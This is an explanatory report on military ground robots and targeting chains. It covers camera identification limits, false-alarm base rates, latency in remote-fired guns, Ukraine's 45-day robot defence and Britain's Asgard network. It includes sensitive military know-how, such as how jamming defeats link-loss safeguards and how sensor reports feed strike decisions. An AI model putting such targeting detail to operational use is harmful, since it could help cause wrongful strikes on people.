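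The farmer in the earlier example was 300 metres away, close enough to meet the identification standard. But at that distance each pixel covers 3 cm, so a pipe 5 cm thick, or a rifle of about the same width, is less than two pixels wide. If the object is a metre long, the camera can recognise it at only about 60 metres when the calculation uses its smallest dimension. Leachtenauer's table also has figures based on the geometric mean of an object's two dimensions, which give a range of about 370 metres. This disagreement is a good reason not to rely on rules made for tanks to identify what a man is holding.

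According to *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), Johnson's original criteria no longer reflect current research, and later models include weather, the contents of the scene and the position of the object. *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric* covers the measure that replaced Johnson's criteria. It also notes that the older detection figures are based on an observer with unlimited time. Someone with 20 seconds to answer an alarm could do worse than the criteria predict.

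### Why a sharper picture may not be enough

Even if a camera clearly shows a man carrying a rifle, he might be a fighter, a farmer guarding his goats, a hunter or a policeman. The answer depends on facts outside the image, such as who he works for, what he did an hour ago and whether people in the area normally carry guns. A neighbour might know these things, but a neural network trained on pictures labelled "fighter" learns to reproduce the labellers' judgements, including any mistakes.

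Hostile intent is even harder to judge, because it concerns what someone is about to do. A man crawling towards a fence could be planning an attack, looking for a lost lamb or hiding from somebody else's gunfire. Images can still be strong evidence of a hostile act, such as a man firing at the vehicle, even if the operator knows nothing else about him.

Surrender often depends on communication. Raised hands usually signal surrender, but a wounded man may be unable to raise his, and from a distance someone lying still could be surrendering, dead or taking aim. A white cloth may hardly show on a thermal imager, which displays warmth rather than colour. A soldier nearby could shout an order and watch the response. A robot's operator can do something similar if the robot has a loudspeaker and the person can hear it and understand the language, but the operator of a drone high overhead may have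 no way to speak to the person.

### An unarmed patrol in Hungary

SZTAKI has equipped an unarmed robot to perform most of this loop. The institute added cameras, lidar and satellite positioning to the Husky, a four-wheeled research vehicle. According to Infostart's *Begurult a magyar robotkutya* (2026), the robot drives preset routes, avoids obstacles and detects when equipment disappears, someone cuts a fence or an unfamiliar object appears. It then stops and circles the object to build a 3D model, which a person or software can examine at the security centre, so nobody has to approach the object.

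Péter Bauer, who leads the project, told reporters that a whole depot could be watched this way, with people stepping in only when there is a problem (Magyar Nemzet, *Ez lehet a jövő?*, 2026). The published specifications suggest more modest abilities. The robot can map two or three hectares, moves at 1 metre a second and runs for four or five hours on a charge. One lap around the edge of a square three-hectare site would take almost 12 minutes, and an intruder could walk faster than the robot.

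A drone can survey the same ground from above while the Husky records what is hard to see from the air, such as plant height. Both follow preset routes, and their data goes into a shared cloud system, according to Origo's *Megérkezett a magyar Terminátor* (2026). RoboHorizon's *Hungary's New Security Guard is a Robot-Drone Team on Wheels* (2026) says the robot can also call in a drone when it finds something odd, but the Hungarian reports support only the joint mapping and describe fleets that share tasks as a future possibility. The robot is still mainly an experimental platform.

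SZTAKI is also a partner in a separate Hungarian programme for dual-use (civilian and military) technology. One of the programme's aims, according to the state research office NKFIH, is a common control system for ground and air vehicles that connects to existing command systems. It is unclear whether the programme includes the Husky.

### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if intruders are rare. In an invented example, 10,000 moving objects pass a patrol robot in a month, including goats, farmers, cars and 10 intruders. The detector catches 95% of the intruders and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

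If 10 of 10,000 objects are intruders, a robot that detects 95% of intruders and wrongly flags 1% of other objects will raise, on average, 9.5 true alarms and 99.9 false ones. Someone who hears that the detector is "95% accurate" could easily assume that an alarm is 95% likely to be an intruder, when only about 9% of the alarms are real.

Catching every intruder would barely change that share. Reducing the rate of wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to almost half. Adding a second sensor with the same error rates, and sounding the alarm only when both agreed, could raise it to about 90%, though the system would miss about one intruder in ten. The 90% figure assumes the two sensors make unrelated mistakes, but they often don't. A deer, for example, can trigger both a thermal imager, because it is warm, and a radar, because it moves.

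This might be tolerable for one robot. Fewer than four alarms a day reach the control room, and a guard can check each one on screen or by driving out. With 50 such robots, the control room would get an alarm about every eight minutes. Operators may start to dismiss the alarms, or they may accept the machine's label without checking it, which is known as automation bias. The calculation also counts any intruder as a correct detection, including a teenager who climbed the fence on a dare. If a force treated each alarm as a target nomination, the share that were lawful targets could be far below 9%.

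It is hard to say how close real patrol robots come to these invented rates. Published accounts of the Hungarian robot give no detection or false-alarm rates, and the 2026 field trials by Jiao and Triest and their colleagues measured driving rather than detection. A useful test would run for months at a working site, through fog and lambing season, and count the harmless passers-by as well as the alarms. Without that count, three false alarms in a month could mean either that the robot discriminated well or that very little passed it.

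## How a distant operator controls a weapon on the vehicle

A soldier who fires a patrol robot's gun from a control room depends on a communications link for everything he knows about the person he is aiming at. The link, which may be a radio signal, a copper cable or an optical fibre, carries pictures to the soldier and his commands to the robot. A delay or break in either direction limits what he can safely do with the gun.

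### Pictures out, commands back

The US Army has fitted a remote weapon station called CROWS to more than 20 kinds of vehicle. It has a daytime camera, a thermal camera and a laser that measures the distance to the target, according to *Remote lethality* (Lopez, 2014). The operator of such a station sees the camera picture with an aiming mark over it. Moving a joystick sends commands to motors that turn and tilt the gun, and the next pictures show where it points.

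Firing usually takes at least two deliberate actions. The operator must arm the weapon before the trigger will work, so a knocked joystick or one corrupted message should not be enough to fire a shot. A stop command makes the gun safe again.

Video needs far more bandwidth than commands, so on a poor connection the picture may freeze while the trigger still works. A frozen picture of an empty road looks much like a live one. Designers therefore have to decide how bad the connection can get before the gun stops accepting commands to fire.

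Nobody stands beside a robot's gun to clear a jam or load another belt. Engineers at Picatinny Arsenal, an Army weapons research centre in New Jersey, built prototypes that could do both on command. They could also change ammunition in about six seconds, including from lethal to non-lethal rounds, which CROWS could not do.

### Following a target and choosing one

Keeping a gun aimed at a moving person with a joystick is hard, so some remote weapon stations have automatic tracking. The operator marks an object on the screen, and the software steers the motors to keep the gun pointed at it. The operator still has to decide whether to fire.

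To choose a target without the operator, software would have to search the scene, identify possible targets and pick one. It could use the same cameras and motors. Robert Testa, who led the technical work on remote weapons at Picatinny, told Lopez that his team could "easily enable" existing weapon stations to aim and fire by themselves. He said that with the sensors and processors of 2014, there would be "little or no assurance" about what they hit.

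Some software only suggests targets. DevDroid, a Ukrainian maker of armed robots, has added a system that detects and identifies possible targets so that operators can spot people at longer range, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The operator still chooses the target, but has little real control if they always accept the software's first suggestion. Published descriptions often don't distinguish between suggesting targets and tracking them. War on the Rocks' *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026) describes a robot that a Ukrainian drone boat put ashore in July 2026 with a machine gun and "an AI-assisted targeting system", which could mean tracking, suggesting targets or both.

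Tracking software can mistake one person for another, so the gun may end up aimed at someone the operator never picked. The operator needs to check the target again just before firing, and may have only a second or two to do it.

### What half a second does

Latency is the delay between an event and its appearance on the operator's screen, or between a command and the gun's response. If the video is half a second late, a person running at 5 metres a second is already 2.5 metres ahead of their image. If they are running across the view, an operator who aims at the image is aiming at ground they have already left. An operator can learn to aim ahead of a steady runner, but that works badly if the runner dodges or the delay keeps changing.

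Testa's team wanted a video delay of no more than a quarter of a second. He said people start to notice the aiming mark lagging behind the joystick at about that delay. Even with that delay, the same runner would be 1.25 metres from where he appeared to be.

Testa thought a ground robot's gun was in some respects harder to operate remotely than an American drone, even though crews fly the drones from the other side of the world over satellite links with much longer delays. A drone launches one missile that can steer towards its target, whereas his team was firing "dumb bullets at 10 per second" among the clutter on the ground.

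Delay also makes the gun slower to stop. Suppose a man drops his rifle and raises his hands in the middle of a burst. If the picture takes half a second to reach the operator, the operator takes half a second to react, and the stop command takes a quarter of a second to reach the gun, then at Testa's rate of fire the gun shoots about 12 more rounds after the man surrenders.

Automatic tracking solves only the aiming problem caused by video delay. Software on the vehicle gets its images straight from the camera, so it can keep the gun on a runner even when the operator's picture is half a second old. It does not help the operator see raised hands any sooner, because the operator is still judging from the delayed picture.

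### SWORDS, an early attempt

In 2007, the US Army sent SWORDS, a small tracked robot with a machine gun, to Iraq. It was an armed version of the Talon, a bomb-disposal robot that soldiers already liked. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, soldiers asked for a Talon with a weapon, and it took six months and about $2 million to develop.

The Army wanted to keep soldiers out of danger. One Picatinny employee had used the Talon in Iraq, where troops sent it ahead to look at roadside bombs. Losing a robot to a bomb was "better than getting a soldier blown up", he said in *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's news service. An armed robot could spare soldiers more of the danger by going first round a corner or into a building.

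Only three of the robots went to Iraq. StrategyPage's *The Cylons Among Us* (2007) reported that they were officially armed sentries and cost $200,000 each, partly because of added safety systems. That August, *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) reported no known use of them in combat. The Army had approved 80 more but said it was short of money for them, and it never fielded them.

In 2008 Kevin Fahey, who ran the Army's ground-force programmes, said the gun on a SWORDS robot had "started moving when it was not intended to move". Nobody was hurt and the gun fired no stray shots. Gizmodo reported that the Army had recalled the robots because of the incident. *Popular Mechanics*, which had published the original story, then complained that others had turned it into a false rumour, according to an extract on Slashdot. The magazine still could not find out why SWORDS had lost its funding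 or what the robots were doing in Iraq. The programme seems to have ended without a confirmed shot in combat, and apparently nobody has shown that the gun's movement was the reason it ended.

Fahey also warned that a really bad accident could keep armed robots out of the Army for 10 to 20 years. The incident shows why designers separate aiming from arming. If a mount turns by mistake while the trigger is disabled, it should not be able to shoot anyone.

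### When the link fails

If a vehicle loses its link, it can stop, go back or carry on by itself. Its owners have to decide which before it sets out, because they can't send it commands once the link is lost.

Testa's rule for the gun was that if the link was lost, the system "will stop doing what it's doing" and would not start anything new. This protects bystanders but leaves soldiers who were relying on the gun without cover. Testa acknowledged that a soldier fighting for his life needed a weapon that did not often stop shooting because of lost messages. The army can also lose the vehicle when it stops. War on the Rocks notes that a broken video link can leave a robot stranded in a crater or on an exposed road.

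A robot that turns back is more likely to survive, but it leaves its post unguarded and has to find its own way, possibly while the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation.

A supply robot that keeps driving after losing its link to the operator may lose its cargo or run into somebody, but if an armed robot keeps fighting without that link, its software has to select whom to shoot.

Ground robots in Ukraine often lose the link to their operators. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the defence minister, called communication the most important and most difficult part of using them, according to OKDIARIO's *Tras el récord de 17.000 misiones completadas en junio* (2026). Hills, buildings, trees and even trenches can block the signal. Manufacturers designed many early robots for a range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres, so an operator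 may need hours of unbroken control. Units switch between radio, the Starlink satellite network, fibre-optic cable and relays carried by drones. Since mid-2026 Russia has used new jammers against the satellite frequencies that Ukrainian Starlink terminals use.

Jamming creates pressure to make the weapon more autonomous. If a safety rule makes a gun stop whenever it loses its link, an attacker can jam the link and then advance. The defender can keep soldiers nearby as a reserve, use a link that is harder to jam, or let the software do more. 24 Kanal's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*, a Ukrainian report on a robot assault, calls for links that resist jamming, such as fibre-optic control, or for elements of AI. Developers are already adding AI so that robots can keep working after losing the signal, according to Mediafax's *Roboții în război*.

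Neither report describes robots that choose whom to shoot. Jamming is a strong argument for letting a vehicle drive itself, since it can then leave a dead spot with its gun switched off. It is a weaker argument for letting the vehicle fire by itself, because a fibre-optic cable keeps a person in control of the gun despite the jamming until something cuts the cable. The Pentagon's policy also mattered to Testa, who in 2014 read it as ruling out an armed vehicle that drove beyond its operator's reach.

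### Forty-five days in Ukraine

In 2025 a Ukrainian robot reportedly held a frontline position for 45 days in place of infantry. The robot, a tracked Droid TW 12.7 made by DevDroid, carries an M2 Browning heavy machine gun. Its operators belonged to NC13, a company of the 3rd Assault Brigade that specialises in ground robots.

*A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (Washington Technology, 2026) describes a robot whose operator was about 10 kilometres away. A spokesperson for the brigade's parent corps called the position a "key intersection under constant adversary attack". Drones overhead watched the area continuously and reported any movement. "Once a threat was confirmed, the operator received the signal and engaged the target", Ukrainian officials said.

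They did not say who confirmed the threat. If the drone crew did, the person firing the weapon was relying on someone else's identification. The robot's own camera was a limited check, since a camera close to the ground shows much less than a drone does. Here the drones found targets for the ground robot, rather than a ground robot finding targets for a loitering munition.

NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevich, said that the robot was alone at the position because "robots don't bleed". A crew about four kilometres from the front serviced it every two days, according to Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026), which relays his interview with Business Insider. Each service took about four hours at first, and two after the unit bought more batteries. By those figures, the robot was out of action 4% to 8% of the time. It also moved between positions when the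 command post asked. Khomenko, writing for the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, describes daily duty cycles. The robot therefore worked the 45 days in shifts, and it is unclear who or what covered the intersection during servicing.

The Droid carries 300 rounds, enough for less than a minute of continuous fire. If the crew reloaded it only when they serviced it, the operator had an average of 150 rounds a day. That is not much for a position under constant attack, so either the attacks were small, the operator fired sparingly, or the defenders also used other weapons. The spokesperson said there was never enough ammunition or battery charge.

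DevDroid priced the robot at $26,000 to $29,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*. The position also needed surveillance drones, spare batteries and a service crew.

Zinkevich first told the story in an interview with DevDroid that news sites picked up in November 2025. In late December the corps repeated it on Telegram with a video, and said that the Russians had failed to get through and that no Ukrainian had died. Zinkevich's unit raises money from the public and DevDroid sells the robot, so both gain from a good story. Business Insider could not verify where or when the corps filmed the video, according to its article *Ukrainian troops say a 'droid' with a .50-cal machine gun held off* (2025). The exact location is also secret, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground robot takes over trench duty, holds line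 for 45 days*. None of these accounts gives the number of attacks or Russian casualties, or quotes a witness from outside the Ukrainian forces.

The date of the mission is uncertain. The spokesperson placed it in summer. Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off*, published in January 2026, placed it in December, which cannot be right because news sites had reported it by 15 November. NC13 was formed in September, so the mission probably took place between then and mid-November, unless the same soldiers began it before their company existed.

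Reporters have since seen the unit fight this way. In September 2026, Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* described NC13 operators in a command centre using handheld controllers to fire a robot's machine gun at a line of trees. The visit makes the method credible but does not confirm the 45 days.

Some retellings also misidentified who fired the gun. According to OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, the "AI system directly engaged enemy forces", but the unit itself says a person fired the gun remotely. The mistake probably began with DevDroid's claim that the robot uses AI for navigation.

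### How unusual an armed mission is

Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times January's 7,511. The monthly figures in Slovo i Dilo's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026) add up to 171,253 missions for the first ten months of the year, almost none of which resembled the 45-day defence.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described October's missions as logistics and evacuation, which suggests that its count excludes combat. Its January statement, *Over 7,000 missions in January* (2026), was broader, covering "combat and logistics missions", most of them logistics. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026), the "vast majority" of missions are simple supply runs.

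The best figure for combat's share of ground-robot missions comes from the brigade that ran the 45-day robot. War on the Rocks reports that about 95% of the brigade's ground-robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and only 2% are combat. At that rate, 31,398 missions would include about 630 combat missions. The national share could well be lower, because few brigades have a company like NC13.

A different percentage often appears in the same news stories. A Ukrainian battalion commander said that robots handled about 80% of the Third Army Corps' frontline logistics, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). That figure is the share of deliveries that robots make and doesn't measure how many robots carry guns.

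The ministry's June announcement also did not say how many robots it had lost or how many missions had failed, OKDIARIO noted. One lieutenant in the corps said his unit lost about three robots a day to air attack, according to UNIAN's *НРК заменит значительную часть солдат в сфере логистики и боевых действий* (2026). Another officer said robots failed to arrive four times out of five in some conditions. Units earn points for each verified mission and can spend them on equipment, so they have a good reason to report every success.

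Larger robot attacks may be coming. Russian channels claimed that 28 Ukrainian ground robots with grenade launchers and explosives attacked near Lyman in late October 2026, and that Russian drones stopped them. Defence24 had found no Ukrainian confirmation of the number or the outcome by 6 November (*28 robots for an assault*, 2026).

### Does an empty vehicle make soldiers more careful?

A soldier who meets a stranger at night may shoot because he is afraid of being shot. A patrol robot has nobody aboard, so its operator can wait, call out a warning or let the other person fire first. If the operator waits too long, the army loses a machine that costs less than many cars.

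Surrenders in Ukraine give this argument some support. Three Russian soldiers surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman in January 2026, according to the Lowy Institute, and NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that at least two prisoners had surrendered to his unit's robots. Foot soldiers approaching the same men might have fired sooner. But these cases are weak evidence because nobody has published how many others tried to surrender and failed.

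404 Media looked into President Zelensky's claim that robots and drones had captured a position without infantry. The closest match it found was an assault north of Kharkiv that The Wall Street Journal had covered. The newspaper reported no surrenders there, and the soldiers who went in afterwards found Russian corpses.

The argument also depends on the robot being alone. Testa's worry about dropped messages concerned a soldier firing "to save himself and his buddies". When a robot's gun protects people nearby, or a force lets its operators shoot to save the robot, the operator may have to shoot as fast as a frightened sentry, with a worse view.

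Critics reply that an army will use force more often if it risks no soldiers. The clearest evidence that robots make dangerous missions easier to order is a rescue in which Ukrainian troops sent six ground robots to fetch a soldier trapped near Russian positions, lost all six, and got him out with the seventh. Few commanders would have sent a seventh team of people. Attacks become easier to order for the same reason, and Ukrainian robots already drive up to dugouts, open fire and withdraw. In The Jerusalem Post's version of the Reuters report, one soldier called a robot "a hunk of iron sent to do the job" and said that "we don't need to feel for them".

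Both sides can be right because they are describing different decisions. An operator who is in no danger may hold fire in a particular encounter, while a commander who risks only equipment orders more encounters. Fewer people die only if the first effect is larger, and published Ukrainian figures do not show whether it is.

The case for restraint is stronger at a peacetime border than at the front. Most people who approach a fence are not attacking anyone, and a patrol robot with a loudspeaker can give them time to explain themselves. NC13's operators had orders to stop assaults, and the machine-gun fire Reuters watched covered a whole line of trees. Such fire keeps everyone in the area under cover, and the operator doesn't need to identify a particular person first.

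## How a ground robot's sighting leads to a drone strike

The British Army is building a network called Asgard that can carry an unarmed robot's sighting to somebody who controls a weapon. It first exercised the network in Estonia in May 2025, seven months after announcing the project, according to Army Technology (2025). Asgard is part of a larger effort called the Digital Targeting Web, on which the government plans to spend about £1 billion. POST, the British Parliament's science office, divides the web into sensors, which detect things, deciders, which work out how to respond, and effectors, which carry out the response. When a ground robot's sighting leads to a drone strike, the sensor is the robot's camera, the decider is an officer using software, and the effector is a loitering munition.

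Asgard consists of linked programs from several companies. In *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* (2025), Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that opposes the project, relays an account of the Estonian exercise that names the main programs. Lattice, from Anduril, carried messages between units. Altra, from the German company Helsing, identified targets and recorded a "fingerprint" of each. The targets then went to PRIISM for legal review, an estimate of the damage to civilians and their property, and a choice of weapon.

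The army wants any sensor to be able to pass target data to any weapon. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026 by RUSI, a London defence think tank, describes this as still more a guiding vision than an operational reality.

### The trials in Kenya

In late 2025 the army tried the whole sequence in Kenya with a Gereon, a tracked robot from the German company ARX Robotics. Soldiers of the 2nd Battalion, Royal Regiment of Scotland, were playing the enemy in an exercise called Haraka Storm. They covered the robot with leaves and sent it up to 10 km forward. It found an imitation armoured vehicle, which the exercise headquarters attacked with a Helsing HX-2 loitering munition, according to Calibre Defence's *Haraka Storm*.

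The platoon's commander, Captain Nathan McCrae, said the robot took about 40 minutes to reach a good viewpoint, much less than a patrol would need. He told the army's magazine, Soldier, in *UGVs put to the test* that he would rather send the robot into unfamiliar ground than send eight soldiers "whose welfare I'm responsible for".

The most detailed account is *Unbemannte Systeme im Aufklärungs- & Wirkverbund* (2025), a sales paper from the manufacturer, ARX Robotics, in the German parliament's lobby register. It argues that the German army relies too heavily on flying sensors, which run out of power within hours and can't work in all weather. ARX says the robot can operate up to 12 km from its operator and stay ready for more than 48 hours. It also claims that the robot and munition together completed all 15 of their missions, each within a few minutes, in difficult weather and varying light.

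Fifteen successes are encouraging but not many. A system that works 82% of the time would get 15 out of 15 in about one in 20 such trials. ARX also doesn't define success. The published accounts of the trial mention no decoys, farm machinery or civilian traffic. If the robot's camera was shown only mock tanks, the trial could not measure how often the robot would mistake a tractor for a tank.

A successful strike also depends on the munition, which can fail even when the robot's sighting is accurate. Calibre Defence reports that the HX-2 succeeded in all 17 of its tests, though that count may include launches without the robot. During British trials in Kenya, one munition from a rival company, Stark, missed by more than 150 metres and another caught fire.

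The army bought its first Gereons, equipped for surveillance, in April 2026, according to Cranny-Evans (2026), in *RAPSTONE*. Two went to Kenya with the army's 4th Brigade for the next Haraka Storm. On 24 November ARX announced that it had become the first company to connect a ground robot to Asgard. The robots detected targets and sent the data directly to the network, and one served as a standing observation post over a supply route, according to LB.ua's *ARX Robotics першою інтегрувала НРК у мережу виявлення цілей Asgard Британської армії* (2026).

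If ARX really was first in 2026, the 2025 strike must have gone through a command system other than Asgard. LB.ua's account of the 2026 exercise mentions no launch. The 2025 trial is therefore evidence that a robot's sighting can lead to a strike, and the 2026 exercise is evidence that a robot can send data to Asgard, but neither is good evidence of a robot, Asgard and a munition working together.

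### From a picture to a point on a map

In an invented example, a Gereon is watching a dirt road when an armoured vehicle pulls off it and stops under some trees two kilometres away. The robot's camera also records a truck that drives on and three people who walk away. Its onboard software picks out the armoured vehicle and draws a box round it.

ARX says the Gereon in Kenya sent live video to headquarters. On a weaker link, headquarters might get only one still image, cropped to the box around the vehicle. The officer who opens it can see the vehicle in detail, but not the three people, who are now somewhere in the trees.

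The software then labels what the robot has detected. ARX describes an automatic "threat classification" when the robot detects enemy vehicles, but recognising a vehicle's type doesn't establish whose it is, just as seeing a man with a rifle doesn't establish that he is a fighter. The label can also hide uncertainty. If the software gives "armoured vehicle" a score of 0.50 and "tractor" 0.45, and passes on only the higher-scoring label, people later in the chain won't know that the scores were close.

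To put the vehicle on a map, the robot needs its own position, the direction in which its camera is pointing and the distance to the target, which it can measure with a laser. A small error in direction matters more as the distance grows. For small angles, the sideways error is roughly

*e* = *R* × *θ*,

where *R* is the distance and *θ* is the error in direction, in radians. At two kilometres, an error of one degree puts the vehicle 35 metres to one side of where it really is. A tenth of a degree puts it 3.5 metres off. The laser may be only a few metres out, so the vehicle probably lies somewhere in a long, thin strip across the robot's line of sight, and the robot's error about its own position moves the whole strip.

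A symbol on a digital map is usually a dot. If the software drops the strip and sends only its centre, the next person sees coordinates that look exact. Thirty-five metres may not matter in open country, where there is one vehicle and the munition has a camera to find it. In a village, it can mean hitting the yard next door to the one with the armoured vehicle. ARX promises "precise" location data but gives no error figure.

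The reported position also goes out of date. A vehicle that starts moving at 20 km/h is a kilometre away after three minutes, so a report without the time of the sighting is of little use, even if the original position was exact.

### When two reports are really one

Before anyone proposes an attack, the network must check whether the new report matches existing data. The Digital Targeting Web is meant to combine data from many sources into shared pictures in near real time, according to the UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026). Software can match reports by comparing type, place and time. With a location error of 35 metres, it may merge two vehicles parked 20 metres apart, or list one vehicle twice because two robots reported different positions for it.

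Matching can also make a weak suspicion look strong. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that an enemy tank is under the trees, which is odds of 1 to 9. How far a report should move those odds depends on its likelihood ratio: the chance of getting the report if the tank is there, divided by the chance of getting it if the tank isn't. A detector that reports 90% of real tanks, and also reports a tank in 10% of the places without one, has a likelihood ratio of 9. The rule is

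new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The robot's report raises the odds that a tank is present from 1:9 to 1:1, or 50%. If a second detector of the same quality independently reports a tank, the odds rise to 9:1, or 90%.

Suppose instead that the second report came from a liaison officer who saw the robot's alert, typed it up and sent it in. He would have sent it whether or not there was a tank, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 50%. Software that mistakes the copy for new evidence will raise it to 90%, and to almost 99% after another copy. An officer who approved 100 nominations marked "90%" would expect about 10 of them to be wrong, but if each rested on one report counted twice, about 50 would be wrong.

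Separate sensors can also make the same mistake, as when a deer fools both a thermal imager and a radar. Suppose headquarters sends a drone to check a suspected tank under the trees, and the tank is an inflatable decoy. The decoy fooled the robot's camera and may well fool the drone's. If the drone confirms 90% of the real tanks but also half of the robot's false alarms, the likelihood ratio of a confirmation is 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8. A confirmation then raises the probability that the tank is real from 50% to only 64%. A different kind of evidence, such as engine noise or fresh tracks, could add more, because an inflatable tank has no engine and leaves no tracks.

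A network can avoid counting copies of the same report as separate sightings if each report records which sensor it came from and why anyone looked there. That record is easy to lose when an allied army passes a sighting on through its own system. RUSI recommends that allies align their targeting systems, partly so that they don't strike the same target twice.

### What the approving officer sees

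Once the armoured vehicle is nominated as a target, it may appear on a screen as a single line with a type, place, time, score and thumbnail image. Asgard's AI also ranks the targets and suggests weapons for destroying them, according to Rozouvan in *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed*. An officer short of time may never open the nominations near the bottom of the list, even if one of them is the real tank.

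Rozouvan gives Asgard's sequence as sense, identify, weapon, decide, effect. Putting the weapon before the decision helps because an officer can't judge the danger to a nearby house without knowing how big the explosion will be. But it also means the officer first sees the vehicle as an attack that is ready to order. If the screen offers three weapons, sending the drone back for another look should be as easy as choosing one of them.

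According to ARX, the commander in the Kenyan trial saw the Gereon's images and data and a recommendation from decision-support software, then chose to attack. The commander could at least compare the recommendation with the images. It is unclear whether the screen also showed the location error, the lower-scoring labels or the origin of each report.

It is also unclear what "legal review" in PRIISM involved. A lawyer might have used the program to read each case, or the program might have checked the target against a list of protected places. The second method would be much faster, but it would miss any hospital not on the list.

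The team behind the Digital Targeting Web has adopted a principle that legal and ethical checks should speed up targeting. RUSI's researchers think this misunderstands what the checks are for, and compare it to expecting friction to speed up a moving object, UK Defence Journal reports. The team is partly right, since staff can do some checks in advance, such as marking every school on the map. But the most important check for the vehicle under the trees is whether anyone has walked up to it since the picture was taken, and staff can only do that at the time, however long it takes.

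### The flight and the damage report

Once the commander approves, a crew launches the munition. In Kenya, according to ARX, the robot kept watching and sent the HX-2 updated positions and images to help it recognise the target on arrival. A robot that can sit in a bush for two days is well suited to this. In the earlier example of the farmer at the fence, the strike relied on a picture several minutes old. Continuous watch would largely solve that problem if somebody looks at the new pictures and can still stop the attack. No account of the trial makes clear whether anyone could have called off the HX-2 in flight.

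ARX lists autonomous flight and autonomous "target confirmation" among the munition's features, so software on the drone may make the final comparison between the picture and the object on the ground. That works well if there is one armoured vehicle and nothing else like it. If there are two, and one belongs to an ally, the software needs information to tell them apart, and a person who approved "the vehicle under the trees" may not have provided any.

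After the strike, the Gereon's camera confirmed the hit. Using the same camera that found the target saves sending another drone to look, but it is an unreliable way to check whether the target was the right one. If the robot mistook a decoy for a tank, it will report a destroyed tank, and headquarters will subtract one from its count of the enemy's tanks. A picture taken from another side, or soldiers who walk over later, could correct the mistake. Until then, the false report stays in the network, where it may make the next false alarm look more believable.

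### Could Asgard attack without approval?

At a briefing in July 2025, officials described Asgard as having a human in the loop. According to Drone Wars UK, the i Paper, a British newspaper, reported after the briefing that the system was "technically capable of running without human oversight", and that insiders had not ruled out operating it that way if ethical and legal considerations changed.

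Neither statement is very surprising. If software already finds the target, ranks it, suggests a weapon and passes on the order, human approval may be little more than a button between two programs, and engineers can easily remove it. It is harder to make the rest of the chain good enough to work without that approval, and a successful demonstration with the button removed would be poor evidence that they had done so.

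The Ministry of Defence says it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon" and wants "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Under this wording, as under the American phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement, a person doesn't have to approve each strike. The ministry could decide that in some contexts it is enough for a person to set limits beforehand and watch. In January 2026 it named 26 companies that will spend four years developing software for Asgard's "decide" stage.

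In 2026, British defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. "Our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop," one official told the newspaper. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said Britain needed to be able to take the human out of the loop when necessary, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti, which relayed a report in The Guardian.

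In the same report, David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said he had changed his mind about autonomous drones. In 2014 he chaired a commission that doubted whether such drones could tell fighters from civilians. He now thinks a machine could follow a moral framework written by people, who would supervise it without approving each attack.

Drone Wars UK shares the critics' fear about speed and describes approval as "merely rubber-stamping", but offers no evidence from Asgard's own exercises. Useful evidence would include how many nominations officers rejected and how many of those rejections were correct. The army has published neither figure for the exercises in Estonia or Kenya.

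### "Ten times faster"

When ARX announced the link to Asgard, it claimed that the army's cycle of detecting, deciding and responding had become ten times faster. *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network* (West, 2026) attributed the figure to the company, but New Atlas stated it as fact in its headline, *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster*. The Polish technology site CHIP pointed out that ARX had not published its method of measurement or any times from before or after the integration, or explained which tasks the AI did.

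The number ten was already popular in the British Army. General Walker used it to describe the 4th Brigade in June 2025, well over a year before the brigade took the two robots to Kenya.

| When | Who | What is ten times greater | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | General Walker, in Army Technology | The speed and reach of the 4th Brigade | The year before |
| July 2025 | British Army | The army's lethality, within ten years | Not stated |
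| June 2026 | General Walker, in a Romanian news report | Targets a corps could strike in a day, at most | Not stated |
| November 2026 | ARX, in LB.ua | The speed of detecting, deciding and responding | Not stated |

These are four different quantities, and one of them is a goal. Other figures are hard to compare with them. When the army presented Asgard in July 2025, Walker said it would help to "double our lethality", UK Defence Journal reported. A year later he said he had been wrong to predict that Asgard would let the army decide twice as fast, because planning for a whole corps (tens of thousands of soldiers) had fallen from 72 hours to one. Digi24's *Un moment «tanc versus cal» al secolului nostru*, the Romanian report in the table, relays that speech from Business Insider. The 72-fold improvement is in planning an operation, so it does not show how quickly a robot's sighting leads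 to a strike.

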